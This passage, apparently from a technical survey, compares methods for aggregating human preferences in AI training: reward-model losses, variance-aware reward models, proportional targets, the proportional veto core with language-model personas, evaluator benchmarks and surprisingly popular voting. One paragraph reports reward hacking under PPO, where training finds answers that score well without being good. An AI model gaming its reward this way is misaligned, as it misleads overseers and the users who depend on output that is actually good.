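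They compared three losses. For each comparison, let d be the score of the option the rater preferred minus the score of the other option. Let σ be the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

- The Bradley-Terry loss is ln(1 + exp(−d/τ)), where τ sets the scale of the scores. It keeps growing as the scores contradict the rater more strongly.
- The soft Kemeny loss is σ(−d/τ). With a small τ, it is close to 0 when the scores agree with the rater and close to 1 when they don't, so the total approximates the number of disagreements.
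- The soft Copeland loss is −tanh(k(σ(d/τ) − 1/2)) + λd²/2. The first part rewards scores that agree with the rater, up to a limit, and k sets how quickly they reach it. The second part penalises large gaps between scores.

In their first experiment, An and colleagues drew comparisons from four kinds of population: one with an ordinary order of quality, one with a very clear order, one with near-ties and one with circular majorities. They measured how often each loss put the Copeland winner first and how far its ranking was from the Kemeny ranking. In the second experiment, they drew each comparison from one of several hidden contexts with different utilities, and also checked whether each loss found the majority winner when there was one.

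The results are described in words and plots, without success rates in the text. With hidden contexts, the Bradley-Terry loss frequently missed the majority winner, soft Copeland found it whenever the winner's lead was stable, and soft Kemeny always found it. In the first experiment, the Bradley-Terry loss failed to find the Copeland winner in the circular and near-tied populations, and soft Copeland was also unreliable when options were nearly tied. Soft Kemeny's rankings were consistently much closer to Kemeny's than Bradley-Terry's were.

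The targets again favour the new methods. The experiments measure agreement with Copeland, Kemeny and the majority winner, but not with Borda, on which the Bradley-Terry loss should do best. The choice makes sense because the aim is to check whether each new loss reproduces the voting rule that inspired it, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately. The results don't show that one of these rules is better for people than another.

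The Bradley-Terry rankings were reportedly far from Kemeny's in all four populations. This is hard to reconcile with theory for the two populations with a clear order of quality. There, a better option should both win its head-to-head contests and have a higher Borda score, provided that a larger gap in quality makes raters more likely to choose the better option. With enough comparisons of every pair, the Bradley-Terry fit and Kemeny should then agree. Too few comparisons, uneven coverage of pairs or incomplete training could each explain the distance, and none of these is a property of the loss.

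The soft Copeland loss may not follow Copeland either. The paper proves that it gets the direction of a single pair right, but any majority-based rule does that. Its behaviour with many options is easiest to see at two extremes:

- If τ is small and the penalty on large gaps is light, each comparison contributes one fixed amount when the scores agree with the rater and another when they don't. The total is lowest for the ranking with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's.
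- If the penalty is heavy, the gaps between scores stay small and the tanh curve is almost a straight line. The best scores are then proportional to each option's wins minus its losses, which gives the Borda order when the data cover all pairs evenly.

Copeland appears at neither extreme. A test that plants a majority winner can't show this, because Kemeny and Copeland both return that winner. The test would need profiles without a majority winner in which the two rules return different options.

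The new losses can also be harder to minimise. Suppose τ is 1 and the scores put two options in the wrong order by 6 points. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is then about 1, which pushes the scores firmly towards the correct order, but the slope of the soft Kemeny loss is only about 0.0025. A pair that starts far out of order may therefore stay out of order, and the final ranking can depend on the starting scores. An and colleagues prove results about the best possible scores and explicitly do not claim that training will find them.

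### Planting disagreement as well as quality

The hidden-context experiment suggested giving each option a spread as well as an average score. A common version is the Gaussian reward model, in which an answer's utility varies from rater to rater with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a over b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / sqrt(s(a)² + s(b)²))

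where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score but no standard deviation, so it can fail to rank the best option first. Suppose A's utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 0.8 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. A beats B in 53% of comparisons and C in 63%, so it is both the welfare optimum and the majority winner. But B beats C almost every time, which raises B's average win rate to 74%, compared with 58% for A, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. A Gaussian model can represent the correct order.

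In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons alone don't determine the means and spreads. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every r. They therefore also label some individual answers, recording whether an answer's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, which they call anchors. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 2.

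They tested this in a simulation with a planted mean and spread for every answer:

1. They represented each prompt and each answer by ten random numbers, and used fixed formulas to turn these into a mean and a standard deviation, which could range from 0.01 to 3.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they calculated the true probability that a rater would prefer the first, and drew several votes from it. (The paper gives the number as 5 in one place and 10 in another.) The share of votes for each answer became the training label.
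3. For the anchor labels, they drew a utility from the answer's planted distribution and compared it with the two thresholds.
4. They trained a Bradley-Terry model, a Gaussian model and a Gaussian model with anchors, all using the same small neural network. They used 10,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

Fang and colleagues measured how accurately each model predicted preferences and how closely its estimates correlated with the planted values. The model with anchors had the best overall results. It improved as the share of anchor labels available to it rose from 10% to 100%, and it outperformed the plain Gaussian model even when the experimenters replaced 40% of the anchor labels with wrong ones.

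The simulation closely suits the proposed method, because the planted utilities follow the normal distribution that the model assumes and the anchor labels come from those same utilities. This design is reasonable for its stated purpose, which was to confirm a proof that two anchors are enough to recover both quantities. It is less fair as a comparison of methods, because the model with anchors receives information that the other two do not. A baseline with an equal number of extra comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from the anchors rather than from more data.

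The ambiguity that anchors remove also matters less for finding the best answer than for measuring disagreement. Shifting all the means or multiplying everything by the same positive number doesn't change which answer has the highest mean or the correlations with the planted values, so these two ambiguities can't explain why the plain Gaussian model correlated less well. A more likely explanation is that raters only compare answers to the same prompt. The model can therefore shift or stretch its estimates differently for each prompt without changing any predicted vote. This weakens correlations across prompts but doesn't change the order of answers to each prompt.

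On real data, Fang and colleagues had no utilities to draw from, so they used scores from an existing reward model or a language model judge and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the simulation, an answer that divides raters sometimes passes a threshold and sometimes fails it, depending on the draw. A single judge's score doesn't show how raters differ. The test with wrong labels doesn't cover this problem, because its errors were random, whereas a judge may make the same kind of mistake throughout.

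The same paper provides some evidence on policy optimisation. The experimenters trained several reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, and used them to improve a small language model, either with PPO or with best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They scored the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, as a stand-in for the truth. The standard Bradley-Terry model, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, and the plain Gaussian model did about equally well in best-of-N selection. Under PPO, results with the majority-label and plain Gaussian models quickly deteriorated.

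Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which training finds answers that score well without being good. They also found that the version trained on majority labels had larger gaps between its scores than the standard one, which would strengthen the push toward high-scoring answers during training. A planted-option test that stopped at the reward model, or used only best-of-N selection, would have missed the problem. However, the smaller models learned from human votes and UltraRM-13b from a different dataset, so part of the decline may reflect different standards for a good answer in the two sources.

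Choosing answers by a cautious score, the mean minus a multiple of the spread, improved UltraRM's ratings in best-of-N selection. This would benefit people if the spread represents error, because caution protects against answers that only seem good. But the score would also penalise an answer for dividing people with different tastes, even when its average utility is the highest.

### When the target is a distribution

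Developers may want a model to give a mix of answers rather than a single winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, whose colour data appeared earlier, aims for a model that gives each answer about as often as raters rank it first. It argues that standard methods ignore minorities. If 50.1% of raters prefer one answer, both RLHF and maximal lotteries give it every time, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points would reverse the result. The paper also aims to limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

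The paper measures success by dividing the probability of each answer by the share of raters who rank it first, and taking the lowest of these ratios. A score of 1 means perfect proportionality, and a score of 0 means that some answer never appears even though at least one rater ranks it first.

Comparisons don't fully reveal this target, even in unlimited numbers. Consider two populations:

| Population | Rankings | First choices |
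|---|---|---|
| One | A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, each held by 1/3 of raters | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 |
| Two | A, B, C held by 2/3 and C, B, A by 1/3 | A 2/3, B 0, C 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. No method that receives only comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

The proposed method instead uses an upper limit on the share of raters who rank each option first. That share can't exceed the share who prefer the option to its strongest opponent. In this example, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. The method sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits, so A gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The score is 0.75 in both populations. Raising a further parameter, sharpness, moves probability towards the options with the highest limits. At very high sharpness, the method always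 returns the majority winner if there is one.

The experimenters first applied the new method to 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a collection of real ratings. They drew 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs and applied each rule directly, without a reward model or language model. With no sharpening, the new method had a proportionality score of 0.49, while RLHF and the maximal-lottery method both scored 0. A single group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 0.06 under RLHF and 0.01 under the maximal-lottery method, and by less than 0.001 under the new method at a sharpness of 1.

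The two older methods were almost certain to score 0, because any method that always gives one answer scores 0 if anyone has a different favourite. This measure therefore favours the new method by construction. The paper's other measure, the rate at which raters prefer a method's choice to a film picked at random, is essentially the Borda score, and it favours RLHF in the same way. RLHF scored 0.778 on it and the new method scored 0.599 without sharpening. The experiment is useful for showing how much popularity a developer gives up for proportionality, but it can't show which target is right.

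The experimenters then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the artificial colour data and on two datasets of answers written by GPT-4.1. In the GPT-4.1 datasets, 80% of simulated raters prefer one type of answer and 20% prefer another. The types differ in either expertise or style. Each table cell gives the win rate against the original model, then the proportionality score.

| Data | New method, no sharpening | New method, sharpness 1 | DPO |
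|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, ten options | 0.616 / 0.088 | 0.843 / 0.0003 | 0.857 / 0.000 |
| Expertise, two groups | 0.761 / 0.143 | 0.764 / 0.127 | 0.770 / 0.132 |
| Style, two groups | 0.840 / 0.501 | 0.853 / 0.364 | 0.848 / 0.379 |

The colour results show the expected trade-off, but the proportionality scores are far below what the rule can achieve. With only two types of answer, the limits equal the true shares, so applying the rule exactly would score 1. The trained models scored 0.50 for style and 0.14 for expertise, where the new method barely differed from DPO. This shortfall can't come from the rule. The data contain only one comparison per prompt, so the model had to generalise from other prompts, and either its estimates of the limits or the later policy training could have gone wrong. Measurement error may also have contributed, because GPT-4.1 classified the trained models'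 answers too, and the paper attributes the blurred trade-off to GPT-4.1's mistakes.

Proportionality is a poor target when one answer is correct. If each rater independently picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, a perfectly proportional model is right 60% of the time, no matter how many raters there are. The accuracy of a majority vote, however, approaches 100% as raters are added, by the jury theorem.

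## Simulations with language models as raters

In most of the simulations so far, the options are labels or numbers, and the raters' preferences are drawn from a formula. A language model can instead generate both the options and the preferences. The experimenter gives the model a persona, a short description of an invented person, and asks for that person's opinion on a topic. In further prompts, the experimenter lists many of these opinions and asks the model to rank them as each persona would. The rankings form an ordinary preference profile, so any aggregation rule can be applied to them.

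Some options made this way are near-paraphrases of others, some are too vague to offend anyone, and a few are extreme. Formulas rarely produce options with these features. The personas' preferences are also correlated without the designer having to arrange it, because a persona that ranks one argument for stricter gun laws highly will probably favour similar arguments.

With language models as raters, however, the designer no longer knows the noise model and so cannot derive the best rule from it, as is possible with Mallows or Plackett-Luce. If two personas rank a pair of statements differently, the designer cannot tell from the profile whether the difference comes from their invented values, chance in generating the text, or the order in which the prompt listed the statements.

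### The proportional veto core

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) used an artificial population of this kind to test rules for choosing a statement that a divided group can accept. They started from the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts group statements from members' opinions and picks one using the Schulze rule, which returns the majority winner whenever there is one. They object that such a rule lets a slight majority override everyone else.

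They judge statements instead by the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of raters a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set is large enough. For a group with 30% of the raters, the set must contain more than 70% of the options. The core consists of the options no group can block.

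The critical epsilon measures how far an option is from the core. For each group, let t be its share of the raters and s the share of options that all its members prefer to the one in question. Then

critical epsilon = the largest value of t + s − 1 over all groups, or 0 if no group exceeds 0

Lower is better, and an option in the core scores 0. Suppose ten raters rank five options:

| Raters | Ranking, best to worst |
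|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | B, C, D, E, A |

The four raters who put A last prefer all the other options to it, so A's critical epsilon is 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.2. Six raters prefer A to B, and nobody prefers any other option to B, so B's critical epsilon is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. B is therefore in the core. Borda returns B, while plurality, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries return A.

The measure depends on which options are in the pool, because s is a share of that pool. If the designer adds five near-copies of A, the six raters prefer 60% of the options to B, and B's critical epsilon rises to 0.2. The four raters now prefer only 40% of the options to the best version of A, so that version enters the core.

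Chooi and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Under a rule that ignores duplicates, the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it, whereas under the core even a small minority can block it. They accept that this requires a pool that raters would regard as fair.

### An artificial population with opinions on abortion

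The experiment covered six political topics and went as follows:

1. For each population, the experimenters drew 100 personas from a published set of 815 adults modelled on the US census. The descriptions include occupation, religion, political views and hobbies.
2. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one statement on the topic for each persona.
3. The same model ranked all 100 statements as each persona, by repeatedly picking the ten best and ten worst of those left.
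4. The experimenters drew 20 raters and 20 statements at random and gave each rule only that part of the profile.
5. They calculated the critical epsilon of the chosen statement from all 100 raters and all 100 statements.

They planned ten populations per topic and four draws from each, which makes 40 runs.

The proposed algorithm asks randomly chosen raters, one after another, to remove the statement they like least until only one statement remains. It provably finds a statement close to the core with high probability, however large the population is. But the paper's formula requires about 10,000 statements for a critical epsilon of at most 0.1 with 90% certainty. The experiment tested whether 20 might be enough in practice. It used a related rule, veto by consumption, which always returns a statement in the core of the sample it receives.

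With 100 raters and 100 statements, the critical epsilon changes in steps of 0.01, so the statements that the paper counts as scoring below 0.01 are the ones in the core.

| Method | Abortion: mean | Abortion: in core | Electoral College: mean | Electoral College: in core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0.0000 | 100% |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 88% | 0.0023 | 85% |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0040 | 78% |
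| Hare | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0233 | 43% |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0460 | 23% |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0108 | 71% |
| Written by GPT from the topic alone | 0.0103 | Not given | 0.0093 | Not given |
| Written by GPT from topic and personas | 0.0030 | Not given | 0.0060 | Not given |

On all six topics, the five voting rules finished in this order and plurality did worse than a random choice. Plurality probably did badly because 20 raters spread their first choices over 20 statements, so a statement could win with only a few first choices, whatever the other raters thought of it.

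This is an easy test, because a random statement is in the core more than half the time. The prompt probably contributed, because it asked every persona to write a "bridging" statement that aims for common ground. People arguing for their own side would probably produce fewer acceptable statements and larger gaps between the rules.

The order of the rules does not seem to depend on the artificial personas. Chooi and colleagues found the same pattern in four collections of real rankings, including one from the Habermas machine's participants, although the rules received the complete data in those tests.

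The paper also reports that statements written by GPT did better than many standard rules, including Schulze. Its figures support this for abortion. On policing, only the version that also received the raters' rankings beat Schulze, and no version did on the other four topics.

GPT's statements did much worse when the population leaned one way. On abortion, the statement written from the topic alone had a mean critical epsilon of 0.28 among conservative personas, compared with 0.02 among progressive ones. A random persona's statement scored 0.14 among conservatives and 0.22 among progressives. Either the compromises GPT writes are closer to progressive views, or GPT plays conservatives as less willing to compromise than they are. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because GPT models both wrote the statements and played the raters.

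When asked to rank all 100 statements at once, the models often returned them in the order of the prompt, or in reverse. When GPT-5 mini scored each statement instead, the correlation between its ranking and the listing order still reached −0.99 in one setting. Picking the ten best and ten worst statements brought the correlation to 0.04. Even then, the rankings made with medium reasoning effort had a correlation of only 0.80 with those made with low effort. The personas and statements were the same, so this gives a rough idea of how much the rankings depended on the settings.

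### Planting an answer or computing it afterwards

In this experiment, Chooi and colleagues generated the whole population and then used its rankings to compute which statements were acceptable, rather than planting a best statement.

A planted answer is fixed before any rater reports, so a test can reveal that most raters are wrong, which is impossible when the correct answer is computed from the full profile. If GPT-5 mini makes every persona overrate polished prose, the error affects both the rankings that the rules receive and the rankings that determine the correct answer, so the rules can score well by choosing polished statements.

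The experiment measures how much a rule loses by receiving only part of the profile and how far its aim differs from the chosen criterion. Veto by consumption has the same aim as the criterion, so with all 100 raters and statements it would score 0 in every run.

Computing the answer afterwards is still reasonable for a topic such as abortion, where a designer who declared one statement correct would only be adding an opinion. It also lets the designer apply several criteria to the same population. A planted answer is better when the designer can control the quality of the text.

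### Pairs with a known better member

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tests evaluators, which are language models that score the work of other models. The researchers had an AI agent handle the same customer-service task twice, with hidden instructions to perform at two different levels out of bad, acceptable and good. Both instructions concerned the same criterion, which was friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. The conversation with the higher instructed level is the planted better one.

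An agent told to be cold may stay polite, so two small language models compared the conversations in each pair without seeing the instructions. The program discarded any pair in which either model preferred the wrong conversation. The process allowed up to three attempts for each of 1,125 combinations of task and criterion, and it produced 1,000 pairs for about $24.

To check the labels, six people judged 150 unfiltered pairs, with three people judging each pair. The table shows how often the majority chose the planted conversation. Random guessing would give 50%.

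| Pairs | Number | Majority agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 73.3% |
| Kept by both filters | 104 | 84.6% |
| Rejected by the first filter | 36 | 38.9% |
| Rejected by the second filter | 10 | 80.0% |

The first filter removed many pairs in which the instructions had failed, but the second made little difference. Among the remaining pairs, agreement was 93% for friendliness, 81% for clarity and 78% for solving the problem.

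This check is good evidence that the instructions usually changed the conversations in the intended direction and that people could notice the change. It is weaker evidence that one conversation in each pair is simply better. On average, any two of the three annotators agreed on only 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 51%. Some of the disagreement with the labels may be human error, and some may arise because people want different things from a customer-service agent. The annotators were also engineers and computer scientists at the authors' own company, who may not judge as customers would.

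The benchmark that supplied the tasks automatically checks whether the agent completed them, and its results give independent reason for a similar doubt. In 271 of the 329 pairs that were supposed to differ in solving the problem, both conversations got the same result. The better one may have explained a refusal more clearly or come closer to a solution, but the difference was too small for this check to detect.

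The filters also make the final dataset easier for language models. In 22 of the 46 rejected pairs, the human majority agreed with the label, but the model that rejected the pair did not. In these cases a language model misjudged what people prefer, so a test of evaluators should include them.

An evaluator's score against the labels also doesn't show how often it agrees with people. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 25 evaluators in the study, matched 85.1% of the labels. If people agree with 84.6% of the labels, Claude could agree with people on anywhere from about 70% to 95% of pairs, depending on how often they disagree with the labels on the same pairs.

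Chang and colleagues tested evaluators one at a time and did not compare aggregation rules. Their data would not distinguish the rules, because each comparison has only two options. A designer could instead generate a response at each of the three levels for every task, ask many raters to rank the responses, and count how often each rule selects the one generated with instructions to be good.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

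Having people check the options does not show whether the personas rank them as people would. Researchers usually test personas by giving them questions from a survey that real people have answered.

An early study, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023), found that a model prompted with demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, according to the review in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to adopt personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study. However, the same review cites this paper as evidence that simulated answers can misrepresent how much people vary across the population and within subgroups.

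Too little variety among simulated raters within a group can change which option wins. Suppose 60% of raters belong to one group and 40% to another, and that 55% of the first group and 10% of the second prefer A to B. Overall, 37% prefer A, so B wins. If a model gives every persona the most common view in its group, it represents each group's majority correctly, but 60% of personas prefer A, so A wins.

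*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) found this kind of flattening in four language models, using studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. It also found that the models misrepresented groups, and it argues that both problems likely follow from how such models are trained. Pew Research Center reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. The last point is a reason for caution about the conservative personas in the abortion experiment.

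Accuracy also depends on how familiar the question is. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the pattern is plausible, because published polls on familiar questions are probably in the models' training data. AI training is closer to the unfamiliar case, because it involves comparing new chatbot answers that no public poll has covered.

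Errors for small groups can be much larger than the overall error. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an earlier Verasight comparison in which the average error was about 8 points for the main demographic subgroups and 30 points for Pacific Islanders. This matters for the proportional veto core, which is meant to protect small groups.

Other recent evidence is more mixed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questionnaire items about work. They scored each artificial sample by its similarity to 263 real respondents, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between items. The best models scored higher than a second sample of 100 real people, with the top model reaching 0.813 out of 1. But a statistical model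 fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.824 without using a language model. At this sample size, the measure cannot show whether a language model is as good as a sample of real people.

The same study suggests a limit on how well demographic personas can simulate individuals. A regression on the profiles, which included age, education and job, predicted individuals' answers only 1% better than using the answer frequencies of other respondents. Even a perfect simulator could gain little from such profiles, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend aiming for a realistic sample rather than realistic individuals. That may be enough for testing an aggregation rule, provided the sample has the right mix of rankings.

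Simulations of people tend to be more accurate when they draw on richer information about each person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a study by Park and colleagues that used interviews to build simulated versions of 1,052 Americans. These matched people's survey answers almost as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again, while versions built only from demographic facts did worse. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also cite work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

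The choice of model and prompt can matter as much as the persona. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that accuracy differed substantially, results for subgroups were weak, and answers were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Survey answers from language models also depend on the order and labels of the choices, much like the rankings that followed the listing order. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite evidence that correcting for these effects moves the answers towards an even split, so some apparent opinions only reflected the position of a choice on the list.

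Newer models do not reliably solve these problems. In five of the ten product lines that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling noise could explain, and it did not score higher by that much in any of them. A result from one model, such as the ranking of rules on GPT-5 mini's personas, therefore needs repeating with other models, prompts and listing orders to see whether it holds.

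## Tests on people where the right answer is known

A tester can also use real people instead of simulated raters, and ask them to rank things whose true order the tester knows, such as countries by population. That order serves as the planted answer, and the errors are ones people actually make. The tester no longer chooses the noise model, but can still make the questions easier or harder.

### Puzzles and dots

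Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, ran a test of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used two tasks, each with four options to rank:

- **Sliding puzzles.** An 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles until the numbers are in order. Raters ranked four scrambled boards by how few moves each needed. The boards always differed by three moves, but the shortest solution took 5, 7, 9 or 11. Longer solutions made the boards harder to compare.
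- **Dots.** Raters ranked four pictures from fewest dots to most. The first picture had 200 dots, and each of the others had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before. Smaller steps made the task harder.

For each task and difficulty level, the experimenters made 40 sets of options and collected about 20 rankings of each. This gave them roughly 6,400 rankings from 1,300 people, at ten cents a ranking. They then applied five rules to the rankings from randomly drawn groups of ten raters: plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a Thurstone fit. Maximin scores each option by its result in its worst head-to-head contest. A Thurstone fit resembles a Bradley-Terry fit but assumes normally distributed noise.

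Mao and colleagues had also run the rules on simulated groups of the same size, with 100,000 profiles at each noise level. Half the simulations used the Mallows model and half used normally distributed noise. Comparing the simulations with the results from people therefore shows whether standard noise models predict which rule works best on people.

| Aim | Simulated raters | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
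| Find the best option | Plurality was worst throughout, and Borda was usually best or level with the best | Borda was consistently among the worst, and plurality was never worst |
| Recover the whole ranking | Plurality and maximin did clearly worse than the rest | Plurality and maximin again did clearly worse, with no clear winner among the rest |

The simulations predicted fairly well which rules would recover the whole ranking, but poorly which would find the best option. A developer who used them to choose a rule for picking one winner would probably have chosen Borda, which was among the least accurate rules on both human tasks.

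The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Some gaps between rules were significant at the 1% level, but the experimenters drew their groups of ten repeatedly from the same 40 sets, which reduces the noise from the choice of raters without adding new puzzles. With 40 independent sets, a recovery rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, although comparisons between rules on the same sets are more precise. The similar pattern in both tasks is better evidence for the reversal than any single gap.

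### Uneven effort can favour plurality

One likely reason for the reversal is that the human raters differed greatly in effort, whereas the simulated raters were all equally accurate. Most people judged the puzzles quickly in their heads, but some used pencil and paper or built a physical puzzle, and a few wrote programs to find the exact answer.

Careless rankings can do more damage under Borda than under plurality. Suppose three of ten raters know the true order of four options and the other seven rank at random. Plurality then finds the best option about 84% of the time, counting ties fractionally, and Borda at most about 73% of the time. A rater who knows the order puts the best option ahead of the second-best by one vote under plurality and one point under Borda. But a rater who guesses can put the second-best ahead by only one vote under plurality, compared with up to three points under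 Borda.

This explanation fits the puzzles better than the dot task. Mao and colleagues chose the dot task because extra effort should make little difference to it, and they were more surprised that the noise models failed there than on the puzzles. Some raters may have been careless with the dots too, but the experiment did not measure this.

### Surprisingly popular voting

None of these rules can be expected to work when most raters make the same mistake. For example, a majority often says yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although the capital is Harrisburg. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" algorithm for such cases. Each rater answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The algorithm then selects the answer that is more common than the raters predicted.

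Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, explain the idea with the following numbers. Suppose 60% of people say yes. They think the answer is obvious and predict that 90% of others will say yes. The 40% who say no know that the mistake is common, so they predict 60%. The average prediction for yes is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Only 60% answered "yes", fewer than predicted, while 40% answered "no", more than the predicted 22%. The method therefore selects "no", which is correct.

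With two answers, a and b, the method selects a if

f(a) × g(b | a) > f(b) × g(a | b)

Here f(a) is the share of raters who answer a, and g(b | a) is the average share of b answers those raters predict. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for yes and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for no. An answer gets a higher value when its supporters expect more people to disagree with them.

The method therefore requires informed raters to know that others are misinformed. If the 40% who say no assumed that nearly everyone knew the capital, and predicted only 10% for yes, the average prediction for yes would fall to 58%. Yes would then be surprisingly popular at 60%, so the method would return the wrong answer.

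### From two answers to a ranking

Few people could predict how often each of the 24 possible rankings of four options will occur, so Hosseini, Shah and colleagues asked for a simpler prediction, such as the most common first choice or the most common ranking. They then applied the two-answer method to each pair of options. Their 720 participants on Mechanical Turk ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Combining votes with predictions worked better than the ordinary voting rules they tried, even where the votes alone and the predictions alone were no better than random guesses. They set the method's two parameters on some of the questions and tested it on others, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

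*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) extended the method to longer lists of 36 countries, 36 films and 36 paintings. The 432 participants saw five items at a time, spaced six places apart in the true order, and answered in nine formats. In one, they picked their top three and predicted how others' answers would rank all five. Each question received 16 answers in each format. The more successful of two new methods, Partial-SP, corrects the order within each group of five and then combines the groups with an ordinary rule such as Borda or Copeland.

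The same three researchers later released the data. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) describes 12,384 answers from 1,152 people. The numbers and designs match the two earlier samples of 720 and 432 people, so the dataset appears to combine those samples rather than add a new replication.

The table shows the *SP-Rank* results for the five-item questions, averaged over the three subjects. Each cell gives two correlations with the true ranking of 36 items, the first from votes alone and the second from votes and predictions. The correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing would give 0, and 0.80 means 90% of pairs are in the right order.

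| Vote and prediction | Borda | Copeland | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one, top one | 0.11 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| Top two, top two | 0.08 / 0.62 | 0.09 / 0.72 | 0.40 / 0.81 |
| Top three, full ranking | 0.02 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.41 / 0.92 |
| Full ranking, full ranking | 0.03 / 0.67 | 0.09 / 0.81 | 0.40 / 0.86 |

In most of these cells, asking for predictions improves the result far more than switching between Borda and Copeland does. Both the questionnaire and the rule differ in this comparison, because the ordinary rules never receive the predictions. The comparison also concerns whole rankings, and Mao and colleagues found that the best rule for a whole ranking can be poor at finding the best option.

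### A possible leak of the true order

The improvement is large enough to need checking. When people ranked all five items and predicted a full ranking, the correlation with the truth within each group of five was 0.03 to 0.07 using votes alone and 0.83 to 0.85 using votes and predictions together. For this to be right, the predictions of people whose votes were barely better than guesses would have to contain nearly all the information missing from the votes.

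The published pseudocode for Partial-SP suggests one thing to check. People predicted an order, not percentages, so the method has to convert their predictions into numbers. For a pair a and b, it treats a rater who voted for a and expects most people to agree as predicting 55% agreement. A rater who voted for b and expects most people to agree counts as predicting 90%. If all raters expect agreement, a wins whenever

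f(a) × 0.45 > f(b) × 0.10

so 19% of the votes are enough. The pseudocode doesn't specify which option in each pair is a. If the program took the options in their true order, the better option would have a large built-in advantage.

The results for maximin raise a similar question. It reached a correlation of 0.40 over all 36 items from votes alone, but only 0.04 within the groups of five when people gave full rankings. Votes that barely reveal the order of five items should not reveal the order of 36. A program that left tied items in their original order could produce this pattern if that order was the true one, although the papers specify random tie-breaking.

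There is also evidence against a leak. Hosseini and colleagues report that the method worked with any pair of settings on the correct sides of one half, which would include symmetric settings that favour neither option. The pseudocode keeps the lower-scoring order of each pair, which is presumably a misprint, so the program may differ from the pseudocode in other ways too. Since the data and code are public, someone could settle whether there was a leak by shuffling the labels and rerunning the analysis.

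### Comparing real and simulated raters

The 2024 study also tested whether a noise model could reproduce its participants' behaviour. The model was a mixture of two Mallows groups with the same true ranking at their centre: a minority of experts with little noise, and a majority of non-experts with much more. The comparison had four steps:

1. Measure how far each participant's vote and prediction were from the truth.
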